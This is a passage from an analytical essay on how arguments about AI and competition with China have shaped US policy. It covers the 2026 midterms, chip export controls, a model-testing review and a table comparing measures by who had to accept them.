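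Democrats won both houses of Congress, and most of the Republicans backed by either AI camp lost. A national swing that large probably explains most of the results in the table. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in one poll, fewer than 0.5 percent of voters named AI or datacentres as the most important issue for their vote. In another, 3 percent thought AI was the country's most important problem.

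AI may still have influenced some votes through other issues, such as jobs and electricity bills. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* partly attributes the Democrats' victories to anxiety about AI and technology, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks opposition to datacentres helped shape key races. Technology and AI ranked sixth among the topics Democratic campaigns spent advertising money on, so the campaigns evidently thought the subject was useful.

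### Decisions that the essays don't explain

The United States began restricting chip sales to China in October 2022, 20 months before Aschenbrenner published his essay, so the essay can't have prompted those restrictions. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that it has since "reportedly been influential in US policy circles". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Axios' reporters, who recalled that President Biden's senior officials privately weighed every move on AI "to keep China from beating us". Their recollection doesn't identify who persuaded the officials. People from industry may have persuaded them before the essay appeared, since Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had led a national commission on AI from 2018 to 2021.

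Events explain the turn towards testing better than essays do. The administration had scrapped Biden's testing rules, but it started its own review within two months of seeing what Mythos could do. This is the strongest kind of evidence on the list, because the government's earlier promises gave no reason to expect the change. Anthropic influenced it by building a model and showing it to people rather than through essays. Industry pressure is a more likely explanation for the review's length, which fell from a proposed 90 days to 30 after companies objected.

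In September 2026 the leaders of the major AI companies called for slower development and urgent federal legislation. Trump refused, which suggests that the companies did not control policy. He said that only China was happy about the "conspiracy" against AI and datacentres, and wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic*). Altman and Amodei had spent years warning Washington about losing to China, and politicians who had adopted that argument could also use it against the companies.

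The argument has had most success when few people had to accept it:

| Measure | Who had to accept it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on two Claude models | A few officials | They took effect at once and lasted 18 days |
| A "Manhattan Project" for AGI | Congress, which would have to pay | A commission recommended it in 2024, but Congress has not created it |
| A ten-year limit on state AI laws | Congress | The Senate removed it from a budget bill in July 2025, by 99 votes to 1 |
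| New datacentres | Local voters, where they had a say | They voted against datacentres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026 |

The comparison is imperfect because export controls rest on laws that Congress passed long ago, while the other measures needed new consent. But it is consistent with securitisation theory. Supporters of the limit on state laws had also warned that a patchwork of rules would help China, yet senators of both parties rejected the limit almost unanimously.

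The next test of these accounts' influence will come when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects it to pass a law within months that requires testing and approval of the most powerful models, though Trump would still have to sign it. Amodei has asked for much of this, but so have many voters, and the summer's break-ins gave Congress a reason to act that doesn't depend on anyone's forecast.
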